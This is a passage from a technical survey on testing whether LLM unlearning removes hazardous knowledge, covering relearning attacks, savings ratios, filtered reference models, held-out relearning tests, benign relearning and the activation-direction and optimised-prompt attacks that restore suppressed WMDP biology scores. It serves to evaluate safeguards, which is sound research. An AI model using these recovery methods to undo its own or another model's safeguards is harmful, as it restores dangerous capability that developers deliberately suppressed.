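The choice of unit matters for all these measures. A step is one update to the weights, and a batch is the set of examples used to compute that update. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Compute is counted in arithmetic operations, and ordinary training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of them.

Suppose two unlearned models reach the same target, each example is 200 tokens long, and the tester has found these runs to be the best available:

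| | Model A | Model B | Cheaper to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 3 billion | |
| Examples per batch | 10 | 50 | |
| Different examples needed | 100 | 1,000 | A |
| Steps | 200 | 60 | B |
| Tokens processed | 400,000 | 600,000 | A |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | B |

Model A trains on each of its examples 20 times and model B trains on each of its examples three times, so we can't tell from the table which model kept more knowledge. Steps are probably the worst unit for comparing across experiments, because a tester can reduce their number by using larger batches. Compute is no better when the models differ in size, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. But when an unlearned model and its reference are the same size, tokens and compute give the same ratio, as long as both runs train the same weights.

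The number of different examples best approximates how much information the tester has to supply, because repeating a text adds none. It also takes the most work to measure, because one training run gives scores for many step counts, but finding the fewest examples needed takes a separate run for each amount of data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) varies the amount of data this way and also compares examples from the forget set, the retain set and unrelated text. The count means little unless the tester also describes the examples, since a hundred that state the missing facts aren't equivalent to a hundred on something else.

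### How far the settings move the reading

Relearning can fail because the tester chose poor settings, even when the knowledge is still in the model. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) measured recovery on WMDP's biology questions, then repeated the experiment with a learning rate one tenth as high. At the lower rate, scores hardly changed for any of the models, so a tester who had tried only that rate would have passed them all.

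Chen and colleagues found that too low a learning rate recovers nothing and too high a rate wrecks the model, so only the middle of the range is informative. The optimiser mattered even more, and three of the five optimiser settings they tried failed as relearning tests.

How much knowledge returns also depends on the retraining texts. In the same experiments, texts from a single source brought back little, and a mixture of forgotten and retained material brought back the most. The best learning rate may also depend on the texts. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), the range of rates that undid unlearning was about ten times lower for harmless retraining data than for harmful data. Comparing two sets of texts at the same rate could therefore easily test one at a good rate and the other at a bad one.

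Many researchers avoid the search by giving every model the same retraining and comparing how much comes back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) does this with a deliberately small budget. It acknowledges that a stronger attempt would recover more from every model, and claims only that the order of the models is meaningful. But the order may also change with the settings. Chen and colleagues' unlearning method allowed the least recovery in every test with the mixed data, but the ranking was less stable when they retrained on forgotten or retained material alone. If two models' recovery curves cross, a budget below the crossing point will rank them in the opposite order from a budget above it.

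Runs with different random seeds also give somewhat different curves. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* repeated one comparison with three seeds. Its method reduced the rescaled recovery area with every seed, by 0.101 on average with a standard deviation of 0.032. That is fairly convincing for three runs, though a difference of 0.03 from a single pair of runs would not be.

For these reasons, only the most efficient run found is very informative about a model. If a tester tries five learning rates and the model reaches the target after 900, 300, 60 and 80 steps, and once not at all, the result is 60 steps. The slower runs show only that some settings are slow, and averaging them in would make the result depend on how many bad settings the tester tried. The reference needs its own search, since its best settings may be different. The resulting ratio compares two upper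 bounds, as with program length, and a poor search on either side will distort it.

Picking the best run also biases the score upward, though this is a smaller problem. Deeb and Roger try several learning rates and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on their evaluation questions. Each split has 157 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the highest score may be a few points too high by chance. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another would remove this bias. Counting only the run that needed the least compute also leaves out the compute used to find it, which includes all 40 runs if the tester tried 40.

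### When the reference is too expensive to train

Experiments with image classifiers support Deeb and Roger's complaint that a relearning time means little without a baseline. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes networks trained without one category of image, which therefore scored 0% on it. One relearning procedure raised their accuracy to between 39% and 86%, depending on the category, with an average of about 70%. The original networks, trained on every category, averaged about 85%. Anyone who saw only that recovery might have concluded that the networks already contained knowledge of the missing category. A second procedure raised the same networks to an average of only 23%, so a baseline applies only to the procedure used to measure it.

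The proper reference for a large language model is the same model pretrained again without the hazardous texts, but Deeb and Roger consider this too expensive to be practical. A few models pretrained this way exist, including the filtered ones from *Deep Ignorance*, but their step counts can't be used as the reference for a much larger model trained on different text, because that model may learn new material at a different speed.

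Planting the knowledge through fine-tuning takes less compute. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people and their randomly chosen years of birth, then made it unlearn them. The model from before fine-tuning can act as the reference, so no extra training is needed to produce one. However, Deeb and Roger point out that facts learned in fine-tuning may respond to unlearning differently from facts learned in pretraining. A method could score well on planted birth years and still fail to remove the virology knowledge a model learned in pretraining.

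A tester can also use new material as the baseline, as Ebbinghaus did. The unlearned model relearns the removed facts, a fresh copy of it learns the same number of invented facts of the same form, and the tester compares how much training each took. If unlearning made the model slower to learn anything, both amounts rise, so their ratio is less distorted than it would be with a separate reference model. But real facts are usually easier to guess than invented ones, so a model that never knew them would still learn them somewhat faster. The comparison would also fail to detect if a developer had slowed down training on the forgotten subject alone.

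An imprecise reference matters more when the unlearned model recovers slowly. Suppose the tester knows only that a never-taught model would need between 1,000 and 4,000 steps. If the unlearned model needs 50, the savings ratio is between 95% and 99%, and unlearning has clearly failed. If it needs 900, the ratio could be anywhere from 10% to 78%. With a rough reference, the tester can therefore detect bad unlearning but can't confirm good unlearning, which is partly why Deeb and Roger instead test on facts they leave out of the retraining.

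## Recovery costs of unlearned models and of models never taught

Two research groups have filtered pretraining data to train reference models that were never taught the dangerous material. The groups then retrained these models alongside others that had learned the material and received safeguards afterwards.

### How little retraining undoes a safeguard

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested safeguards against attackers who can alter the model itself. They found that such attacks could easily undo even defences built to resist them, and released 64 models so that others could study why some suppression is weak and some robust. Their retraining runs were very small, with none using more than 128 different examples or 16 steps, according to a tally by O'Brien and colleagues.

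The tally covers ten earlier works that tried to recover biology knowledge in models with at least a billion parameters. Their maximum run lengths ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and the largest training set had about 54,000 examples. These numbers describe whole runs, some of which continued well after the attack had succeeded, so they are upper limits on the recovery cost where an attack worked.

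A model probably can't learn a subject like virology from 128 examples, so quick recovery after retraining on that many suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the model. But retraining can also repair general damage from unlearning, or restore the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Giving the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge shows how much of the gain comes from such effects.

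### Ten thousand steps on filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included academic papers and instructions. Their two filters treated the web text identically, but in the final mixture the strict filter removed 9.36% of the documents and the mild one removed 4.96%. The filtered models read some documents more than once to reach 550 billion tokens.

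For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, alone and with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model to resist.

Filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally good before retraining. On the stricter set of 868 biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered model 34.7% and the mildly filtered one 33.9%. Circuit breaking lowered scores on multiple-choice questions slightly more than filtering did. Filtering worked slightly better on a version of the test that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

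The researchers then retrained the models with two passes through the biology documents that had supplied the filter's list of terms. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or 0.06% of the pretraining tokens. By the researchers' estimate, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the existing post-training safeguards. With a filtered model as the never-taught reference, the savings ratio for those safeguards is above 90%. It could be higher, because the filtered models were still resisting when the retraining ended.

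The recovery cost for the filtered models is less certain than the number of steps makes it look. O'Brien and colleagues plotted the average of four runs instead of the best one. Two of the runs updated all the weights, and two trained small adapters. In a side experiment, a small change to the training schedule made retraining slightly more effective. They acknowledge that other attacks could probably recover more knowledge from their models.

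A second test gives better evidence about what the weights contained. The researchers repeated the retraining with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. General encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models specialist virology, so those models must already have held most of the knowledge they recovered.

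O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice biology questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the mildly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained terms from their list. Both models gained about 2 percentage points, so the gap between them remained.

The multiple-choice test is still a crude measure of dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives 25%, and the filtered models scored only about 9 points below the unfiltered model, so they kept about half of its lead over guessing. Scores can also rise for reasons other than knowledge. When the researchers rewrote the biology documents to contain false information and trained filtered models on them, scores often went up. The false information couldn't have taught the models correct biology, and the researchers suspect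 that the models had learned cues for spotting the right option.

Filtering doesn't always make a model much harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was pretrained without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, using 3,900 examples and 1,218 steps, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can show without special knowledge. For such tendencies, a low recovery cost is weak evidence of what the model learned earlier, because a model that never saw the material also needs little training.

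### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made a similar comparison with a finer filter. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

A document filter has to keep or discard whole documents, which works poorly for medical text. The document classifier in this study flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, and only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore trained another classifier to label individual tokens. One version of their method, loss masking, keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other, removal, also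 replaces each medical token in the input with a blank marker.

Both kinds of filtering brought the 1.8-billion-parameter models' scores on two medical exams down to about the level of guessing. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal described a cold as "a lack of heat".

For the retraining test, Rathi and Radford trained each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They tried several settings for each model and kept the one that got there in the fewest steps, so the comparison doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. They also retrained an unfiltered model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, the method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. The filtered models needed between 1.5 and 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, which gives these savings ratios at 1.8 billion parameters:

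| Reference model | Tokens needed, relative to RMU | Savings ratio of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 times | 67% |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 times | 92% |

The unlearned model is the same in every row. Its savings ratio varies so much because the reference models differ in how much medicine they learned. The document-filtered model was still trained on medical passages in documents that the filter kept, so it is a poor substitute for a model that was never taught. The model trained with removal comes closest, so 92% is probably the fairest of the three figures. But it may be somewhat too high, because token filtering also left the models knowing slightly less biology.

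The gap between RMU and filtering also widened with model size. Larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining compute, and this share fell faster for RMU than for filtering. If the trend continues, RMU would do even worse against filtering in models of the size that companies release, but the largest model tested is small by current standards.

### Why a 7,000-fold slowdown is not a recovery cost

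Rathi and Radford's best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for token removal in their largest model, against about 30-fold for document filtering. It comes from a different calculation, which involves no retraining. They measure the filtered model's loss on medical text and then estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed in pretraining to reach the same loss:

slowdown = C_f ÷ C_b,

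where C_f is the compute used to train the filtered model and C_b is the compute at which an unfiltered model has the same medical loss. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute.

To estimate C_b, they use the fact that loss falls predictably as compute grows. If an unfiltered model's loss is L_b(C) = k × C^(−α), where k and α are constants fitted to the data, then

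slowdown = (L_f ÷ L_b(C_f))^(1/α),

where L_f is the filtered model's loss. Since α is usually small, modest differences in loss turn into enormous differences in compute. Suppose α is 0.05. A loss 19% above the unfiltered model's then gives a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 56% above it gives about 7,000. If α were 0.06 instead, the same 56% would give only about 1,700.

We can also express the slowdown as a model size. In compute-optimal training, tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. By this measure, the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters is about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and the model trained with removal matches an unfiltered one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the curve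 below that size.

The slowdown measures how poorly a model currently predicts medical text, which can be very different from how much retraining it needs. After unlearning, the RMU model's loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with removal, so the formula would give it a slowdown far larger than 7,000. Yet its loss dropped steeply within a couple of retraining steps, and it recovered before any of the filtered models. The two measures also diverge among the filtered models, where removal and document filtering differ by a factor of more than 200 in slowdown but only about 9 in retraining tokens.

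The slowdown is more informative when comparing models that have only had filtered pretraining, because no unlearning has scrambled what they know. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the slowdown shrank as more medical text got past the filter. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, and random errors in the token labels also made it much less effective.

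### Localising knowledge and distilling it away

Gradient routing, which Shilov and colleagues (2025) develop in *Beyond Data Filtering*, falls between filtering and unlearning. During pretraining, it restricts which weights the hazardous text can update. This is meant to confine the hazardous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can later remove. Rathi and Radford explain that the method should tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering, because a model that has begun to store a subject in one place may also store there what it learns from unlabelled text on that subject. Any hazardous knowledge stored elsewhere would survive the removal and should reduce the retraining a tester needs to recover the rest.

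Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, start with a model that has already unlearned the material. They then use distillation, training a new network with random initial weights to imitate the model's outputs. The new network has no obvious way to acquire knowledge that the old model holds but never shows. According to Rathi and Radford, the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. However, the experiments were small. O'Brien and colleagues note that the models had at most 500 million parameters and that the retraining lasted at most 500 steps, a twentieth of the number they used in their own experiments.

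Distillation might also help with measurement. If the distilled model needs far more retraining to recover the knowledge than the unlearned model it imitates, that suggests the unlearned model retained knowledge that its outputs didn't show. A developer who can't repeat pretraining on filtered data could then use the distilled model as an approximate reference for a model never taught the knowledge. The reference would be reliable only if the unlearned model's outputs revealed none of the knowledge, and training a new network of the same size still takes a great deal of compute.

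### Forgetting that relearning does not reverse

A developer could try to avoid the need for a reference by unlearning so thoroughly that retraining fails to restore the knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* examines this possibility and calls forgetting reversible if retraining brings the score on the forgotten material back to about its original level, and catastrophic if the model also loses much of the material it was supposed to keep. The goal of unlearning is forgetting that is neither reversible nor catastrophic.

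The researchers sent Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, 100 unlearning requests in a row, using text from scientific abstracts and computer code. They then retrained it on all the forgotten text. With gradient ascent, the outcome depended on the learning rate during unlearning:

| Learning rate during unlearning | Material | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
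| Lower | Forgotten | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Lower | Retained | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Six times higher | Forgotten | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Six times higher | Retained | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the lower rate, the model seemed ruined but recovered completely. At the higher rate, it was so badly damaged that it couldn't recover the retained material either, so its failure to recover the forgotten texts doesn't show that those texts in particular were removed. A tester who checked only the forgotten material would have rated the broken model as the greater success.

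These tests also lack a comparison with a model that was never taught the material. The models were retrained on the same texts that the accuracy test covered, so some of the gain could be new learning. That might explain why several models ended up as much as 4.9 points more accurate on the forgotten texts than they had been originally. The researchers suggest instead that unlearning followed by retraining reinforces useful features.

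One case looked close to the goal. A method that updates only the most influential weights cut accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on retained text raised it only to 46.9%. In another run, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%. But neither run used any of the forgotten text for retraining, and in the main experiments a tenth of that text was enough to restore performance, so these results don't show that the recovery cost is high. The unlearning also lowered accuracy on retained material by 9.6 points in the first run and 14.1 in the second.

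*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also proposes predicting recovery without retraining, by measuring how far unlearning has moved the model's activations. For gradient ascent, the average distance was about 133 for the ruined model and 12 for the one that recovered. But the method that updates only influential weights also produced a distance of about 12 in the run that recovered little. The two runs with a distance of about 12 used different methods and retraining texts, and the paper limits the prediction to cases where the texts and the budget stay fixed.

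### The newest methods

Newer methods try to make recovery slower without wrecking the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* starts from the observation that a model's activations vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions with the most variation, and retraining often reverses over 90% of that change. A simplified model of training gives the share reversed in a given direction as

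share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the amount of variation in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variation therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same extent. Minor component unlearning (MCU) exploits this by leaving the dominant directions out of the unlearning objective, so that the changes fall mainly on the others.

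The formula describes a delay, since the share reversed approaches 100% in every direction if retraining continues long enough. But the paper also argues that retraining signals in minor directions tend to cancel out across examples, in which case an attacker might never fully reconstruct those directions.

The experiments retrain Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on four fifths of the forgotten facts and test it on the remaining fifth. On WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.0%, the results were:

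| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking disrupts the outputs of the layers thought to store facts. An earlier technique, CIR ("collapse of irrelevant representations"), removes dominant directions from each weight update. With the best combination, the model's biology score ended close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. RMU did much worse in this experiment. The model unlearned with it lost almost 20 points on MMLU and still recovered most of its biology score.

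Most of the improvement came from CIR, however. Without CIR, MCU lowered the score after retraining by only 1.3 points. Adding MCU to CIR lowered it by a further 3.3 points, which could easily be chance if the test had about as many questions as Deeb and Roger's splits, which had 157 each. MCU helped more on the cybersecurity questions, where adding it to CIR lowered the score from 37.2% to 31.6%.

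*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) presents LOCUS, an unlearning method that swaps activations between matched hazardous and harmless prompts to find the parts of the network that matter most for the hazardous answers. It then changes those parts while avoiding directions that the model needs for other tasks. On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent on the whole model at a similar level of forgetting.

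To compare recovery fairly, Das and Roy started every method at a WMDP score of about 40% and retrained briefly on the target subject. LOCUS recovered more slowly than the fastest-recovering methods, but its score still rose substantially, and they describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented". A starting score of 40% is well above guessing, so these models still showed some of the knowledge before retraining.

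### Ranking methods without a twin

Neither of these studies includes a twin for its models, meaning a matching model that was never taught the dangerous knowledge. The results can therefore show which method slows recovery more under the conditions tested, but not how close any method comes to removing that knowledge.

Suppose a model recovers in 100 steps after an older unlearning method and in 800 after a newer one. If the never-taught twin would need 1,000 steps, this eightfold increase lowers the savings ratio from 90% to 20%, removing most of the advantage of prior learning. If the twin would need 10,000, the same increase lowers the ratio only from 99% to 92%. Part of the increase might also come from damage that makes the model slower to learn anything.

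O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, which they suggest as a test-bed for unlearning. A developer could apply a new unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then compare how much retraining it and the filtered models each need to recover the knowledge. Few other groups can afford to pretrain their own matched models. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000, for models that they did not intend to be competitive.

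Even these twins are imperfect, because the filters also removed harmless science, which inflates the savings of any unlearned model. In one check, the strict filter's term list caught 98% of the documents about hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the subject. The unfiltered model also knows less than most released models of its size. It scores 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 72.4% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. An unlearning method that matched the filtered twin here might still leave more knowledge behind in a model that had learned the subject better.

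## Separating recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

A tester who retrains a model on the forget set can't tell recovered answers from newly taught ones without a reference model that was never taught the material, and few developers have one. Retraining on only a few texts limits what the model can newly learn, but it may not be enough to bring hidden knowledge back. Using more texts makes it more likely that some of them contain the answers.

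### Holding some facts back

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on facts that they leave out of the retraining. Their held-out relearning test has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the original model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Split them at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V.
3. Make the model unlearn both sets.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T alone.
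5. Test it on V.

Suppose the facts are the birth years of invented people. Learning that Aidan Li was born in 1965 gives a model no clue that Alla Nelles was born in 1936. If retraining the model on Li's birth year and others like it brings back Nelles's, that year must have already been in its weights. Retraining on some of the years can bring back others because the developer used the same procedure to hide them all.

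The argument depends on the facts being independent. If T contained clues to V, a model that knew neither could improve on V by inference. To check for this, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The results are sensitive to small flaws in the dataset. An earlier version accidentally included a few names that appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining on that version recovered the forgotten information. After they removed the duplicates, retraining could no longer recover most of it for two of the three unlearning methods they tried.

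Real facts are harder to separate. Deeb and Roger used dates of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into categories with little in common, and a filtered version of WMDP. For WMDP, they removed questions that tested skills and questions that closely resembled each other, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. In each run, T had four fifths of the questions and V had the rest. They used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the models, because unlearning should remove a fact and not just one wording of it.

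### How much came back

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on harmless text, and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. They counted only runs in which accuracy on retained knowledge fell by 5% or less, and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

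For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Retraining brought back most of the forgotten historical dates even after RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on retained knowledge dropped to 25%.

The recovery rate makes unlearning look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that guesses at random scores 25% and so has a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 65, or 38%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model scores about 57%. It has then regained 32 of the 40 points by which the original beats guessing, so about 80% of the knowledge is recovered.

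For birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning, by contrast, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the dates, 35% is close to what a model that had never seen them would score. Those two methods may have removed the dates, or hidden them in a way that retraining on T doesn't reverse.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was still there. They taught a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn some of them while changing only the second half, so the dates had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test also recovered knowledge from a model trained to resist fine-tuning, though only after a longer search for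 good settings.

Other researchers have adopted the design, including those who tested MCU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* and *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) both report recovery as the accuracy after retraining minus the accuracy before it. This difference can be misleading on its own, and the accuracy after retraining is more informative, because a method that barely unlearns anything leaves little to recover. For example, a model that falls from 65% to 62% and then returns to 65% has a difference of only 3 points.

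### Why rehearsing some memories restores others

Hinton and Plaut (1987) reported the effect behind the test in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They trained a small network to link 100 random patterns of ten binary digits with 100 others, then disrupted what it had learned by training it on five new pairs. Next, they retrained it on some of the original pairs. Early in the retraining, the pairs they left out improved almost as much as the pairs they rehearsed, even when they rehearsed only ten. The pairs were random, so the network couldn't have inferred the left-out pairs from the rehearsed ones.

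Hinton and Plaut explain that each memory is spread across many connections and each connection helps store many memories. Learning the new pairs pushes the weights away from their old values, and rehearsing any old pair pushes them partly back. For a simpler network with no middle layer, they calculate that a small step of retraining on one pair helps another pair about a quarter as much as retraining on it directly. If the network rehearses 50 of 100 pairs, each unrehearsed pair gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units, while each rehearsed pair gains 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25. The unrehearsed pairs therefore improve 94% as fast at first, though the benefit shrinks as retraining goes on.

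The effect also depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, prove that it reverses in simple linear networks if forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero by the same factor. Relearning some of the pairs then makes the others worse on average. In simulations with 50 pairs in each half, relearning one half roughly doubled the error on the other. A held-out test would have found no recovery in these networks, even though they still held all the pairs. If every weight has shrunk by half, for example, doubling them all restores every memory perfectly.

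### Benign relearning

Retraining can bring unlearned knowledge back even when the texts come from outside the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They made models unlearn the WMDP material, then retrained them on general paragraphs based on public articles. They had checked that the paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10. For one version of Zephyr-7B, the average rating was 5.92 originally, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 5.2 after retraining. But the ratings measure an answer's relevance to the question, so a model could improve its rating without getting the facts right.

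In their test with the Harry Potter books, the retraining text is less likely to have taught the model the answer. They removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from that text, and the model still recovered the character's full name. After light unlearning, retraining brought back names like this more than 70% of the time, but recovery became harder as unlearning continued.

Even less text can restore most of the score lost to unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an earlier experiment in which five harmless samples raised an RMU-unlearned model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

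Researchers disagree about why such texts work. Hu and colleagues emphasise how closely the texts relate to the forgotten material. In one experiment, they trained a model to memorise lists of names that included "Anthony Mark", made it unlearn the lists, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model produced "Mark" every time if the pair had originally appeared seven times, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. In BLUR, a later benchmark that sorted retraining texts by topic, texts on the closest topics restored the most knowledge.

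Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence structure matters more than topic. They point out that BLUR's sets of texts differed in size, so some models got more training steps than others, and that recovery often peaked partway through training. When they gave every set the same number of steps and compared the peaks, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. Even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as text about the characters did.

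They then separated topic from structure with TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The model had to recover the full names of authors it had unlearned. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same form of words, but about different authors. To measure how similar two sentences are, Yoon and colleagues use

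similarity = 1 − (fewest single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other ÷ length of the longer sentence).

The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for those about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors brought names back within a few steps, while those about the same authors brought back none.

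Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the repeated wording, "The full name of the author is", and the name itself much less. Retraining restores the wording, and the model then produces the name. When they paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, so that no single sentence pattern dominated it, retraining no longer recovered the names after 50 unlearning steps. But the names may still have been in the weights, and other retraining might have recovered them.

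TOFU's rigid phrasing probably exaggerates the effect, and other results don't fit either explanation neatly. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models unlearned with relatives of RMU. A few samples from the forget set or from related harmless text restored the knowledge fully, but Wikipedia articles did not. The related samples may have resembled the forget set in style as well as topic. The school maths problems in GSM8K have little in common with WMDP's biology questions in topic or wording, but in an August 2026 experiment, training on them raised an RMU-unlearned Llama-3-8B's score on those questions from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to its original 73.2%.

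Whichever explanation is right, the model can't have learned an invented author's exact name from questions about other authors. For testers, the dispute mainly affects which texts they should try before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

### Format, guessing and false recovery

A model can improve on held-out questions without knowing the facts they test. Even if the facts in T and V are independent, the questions may be written in similar ways. A model could learn from T to always choose the longest option, which gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, and do the same on V. In the MCU experiments, the RMU model scored 49.8% on held-out biology questions after retraining, barely more than this strategy would score on the full set. Option length gives no clue in questions about invented birth years, because every option is a four-digit year.

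Feng and colleagues found this kind of false recovery in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Accuracy improved significantly on held-out questions, although Phi-1.5 could not have encountered those authors before this training. If the model had been an unlearned one, a tester might have mistaken the gain for recovered knowledge.

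Prompts can add information too. Feng and colleagues examine an attack that puts 100 optimised tokens before every question and gets nearly 55% of about 1,300 biology questions right. They estimate that the correct answers amount to 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 × 0.55), while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. The prompt is therefore long enough to encode the answers, but that doesn't show that it does, since the attack was optimised on fewer than ten samples. Any answers in the prompt to the other questions would have had to come from another source, such as the original model, which was also used to guide the search.

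A model may also pick the right option without being able to explain it. In the August experiment, removing a direction associated with the forgotten subject from the activations of unlearned models raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and a variant's from 34.3% to 57.9%. But when the models wrote out their answers, only 40% and 47% of the recovered answers, respectively, came with reasoning that supported them. Other responses contradicted the chosen option or gave no support for it.

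Even on questions the same models had answered correctly throughout, the reasoning supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time. Much of the incoherence therefore came from damage that unlearning had already done, so it doesn't mean that more than half the recovery was false. The samples were also small. Still, multiple-choice scores alone would have overstated how much usable knowledge the models recovered.

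### Controls for a sound test

The most important control is to give the same retraining to a reference model that was never taught the knowledge, then subtract its gain from the unlearned model's. If the unlearned model rises from 27% to 57% on held-out questions and the reference rises from 26% to 44%, knowledge left in the unlearned model's weights accounts for about 12 of its 30 points of gain. The subtraction also corrects for cues in the questions that the tester hasn't noticed.

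One reference may not be enough, because training is partly random. When *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) rebuilt its reference from independent runs, the loss shifted by up to 0.93 nats on nine in ten individual held-out facts. A 0.93-nat shift changes the probability of an answer about 2.5-fold. Averages over many facts should be steadier, but a small difference between two models could still be due to chance.

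A tester can also train both models beforehand on harmless questions in the test's format. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a similar idea to separate learning a task from learning facts. It sorts questions by whether the model can already answer them. Improvement on the questions it can answer shows that the model is adapting to the format, while improvement on the others shows that it is learning new facts. But training an unlearned model on harmless questions may itself bring back some of the forgotten knowledge, so the tester should measure accuracy before and after this training.

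The test also needs a score for general ability, because retraining can repair a damaged model. In the August experiment, training on maths problems raised one model's biology score from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score rose from 24.9% to 54.7% at the same time. Much of the biology gain may therefore have been general repair. The RMU model's MMLU score fell slightly during the same training, so general repair can't explain its recovery.

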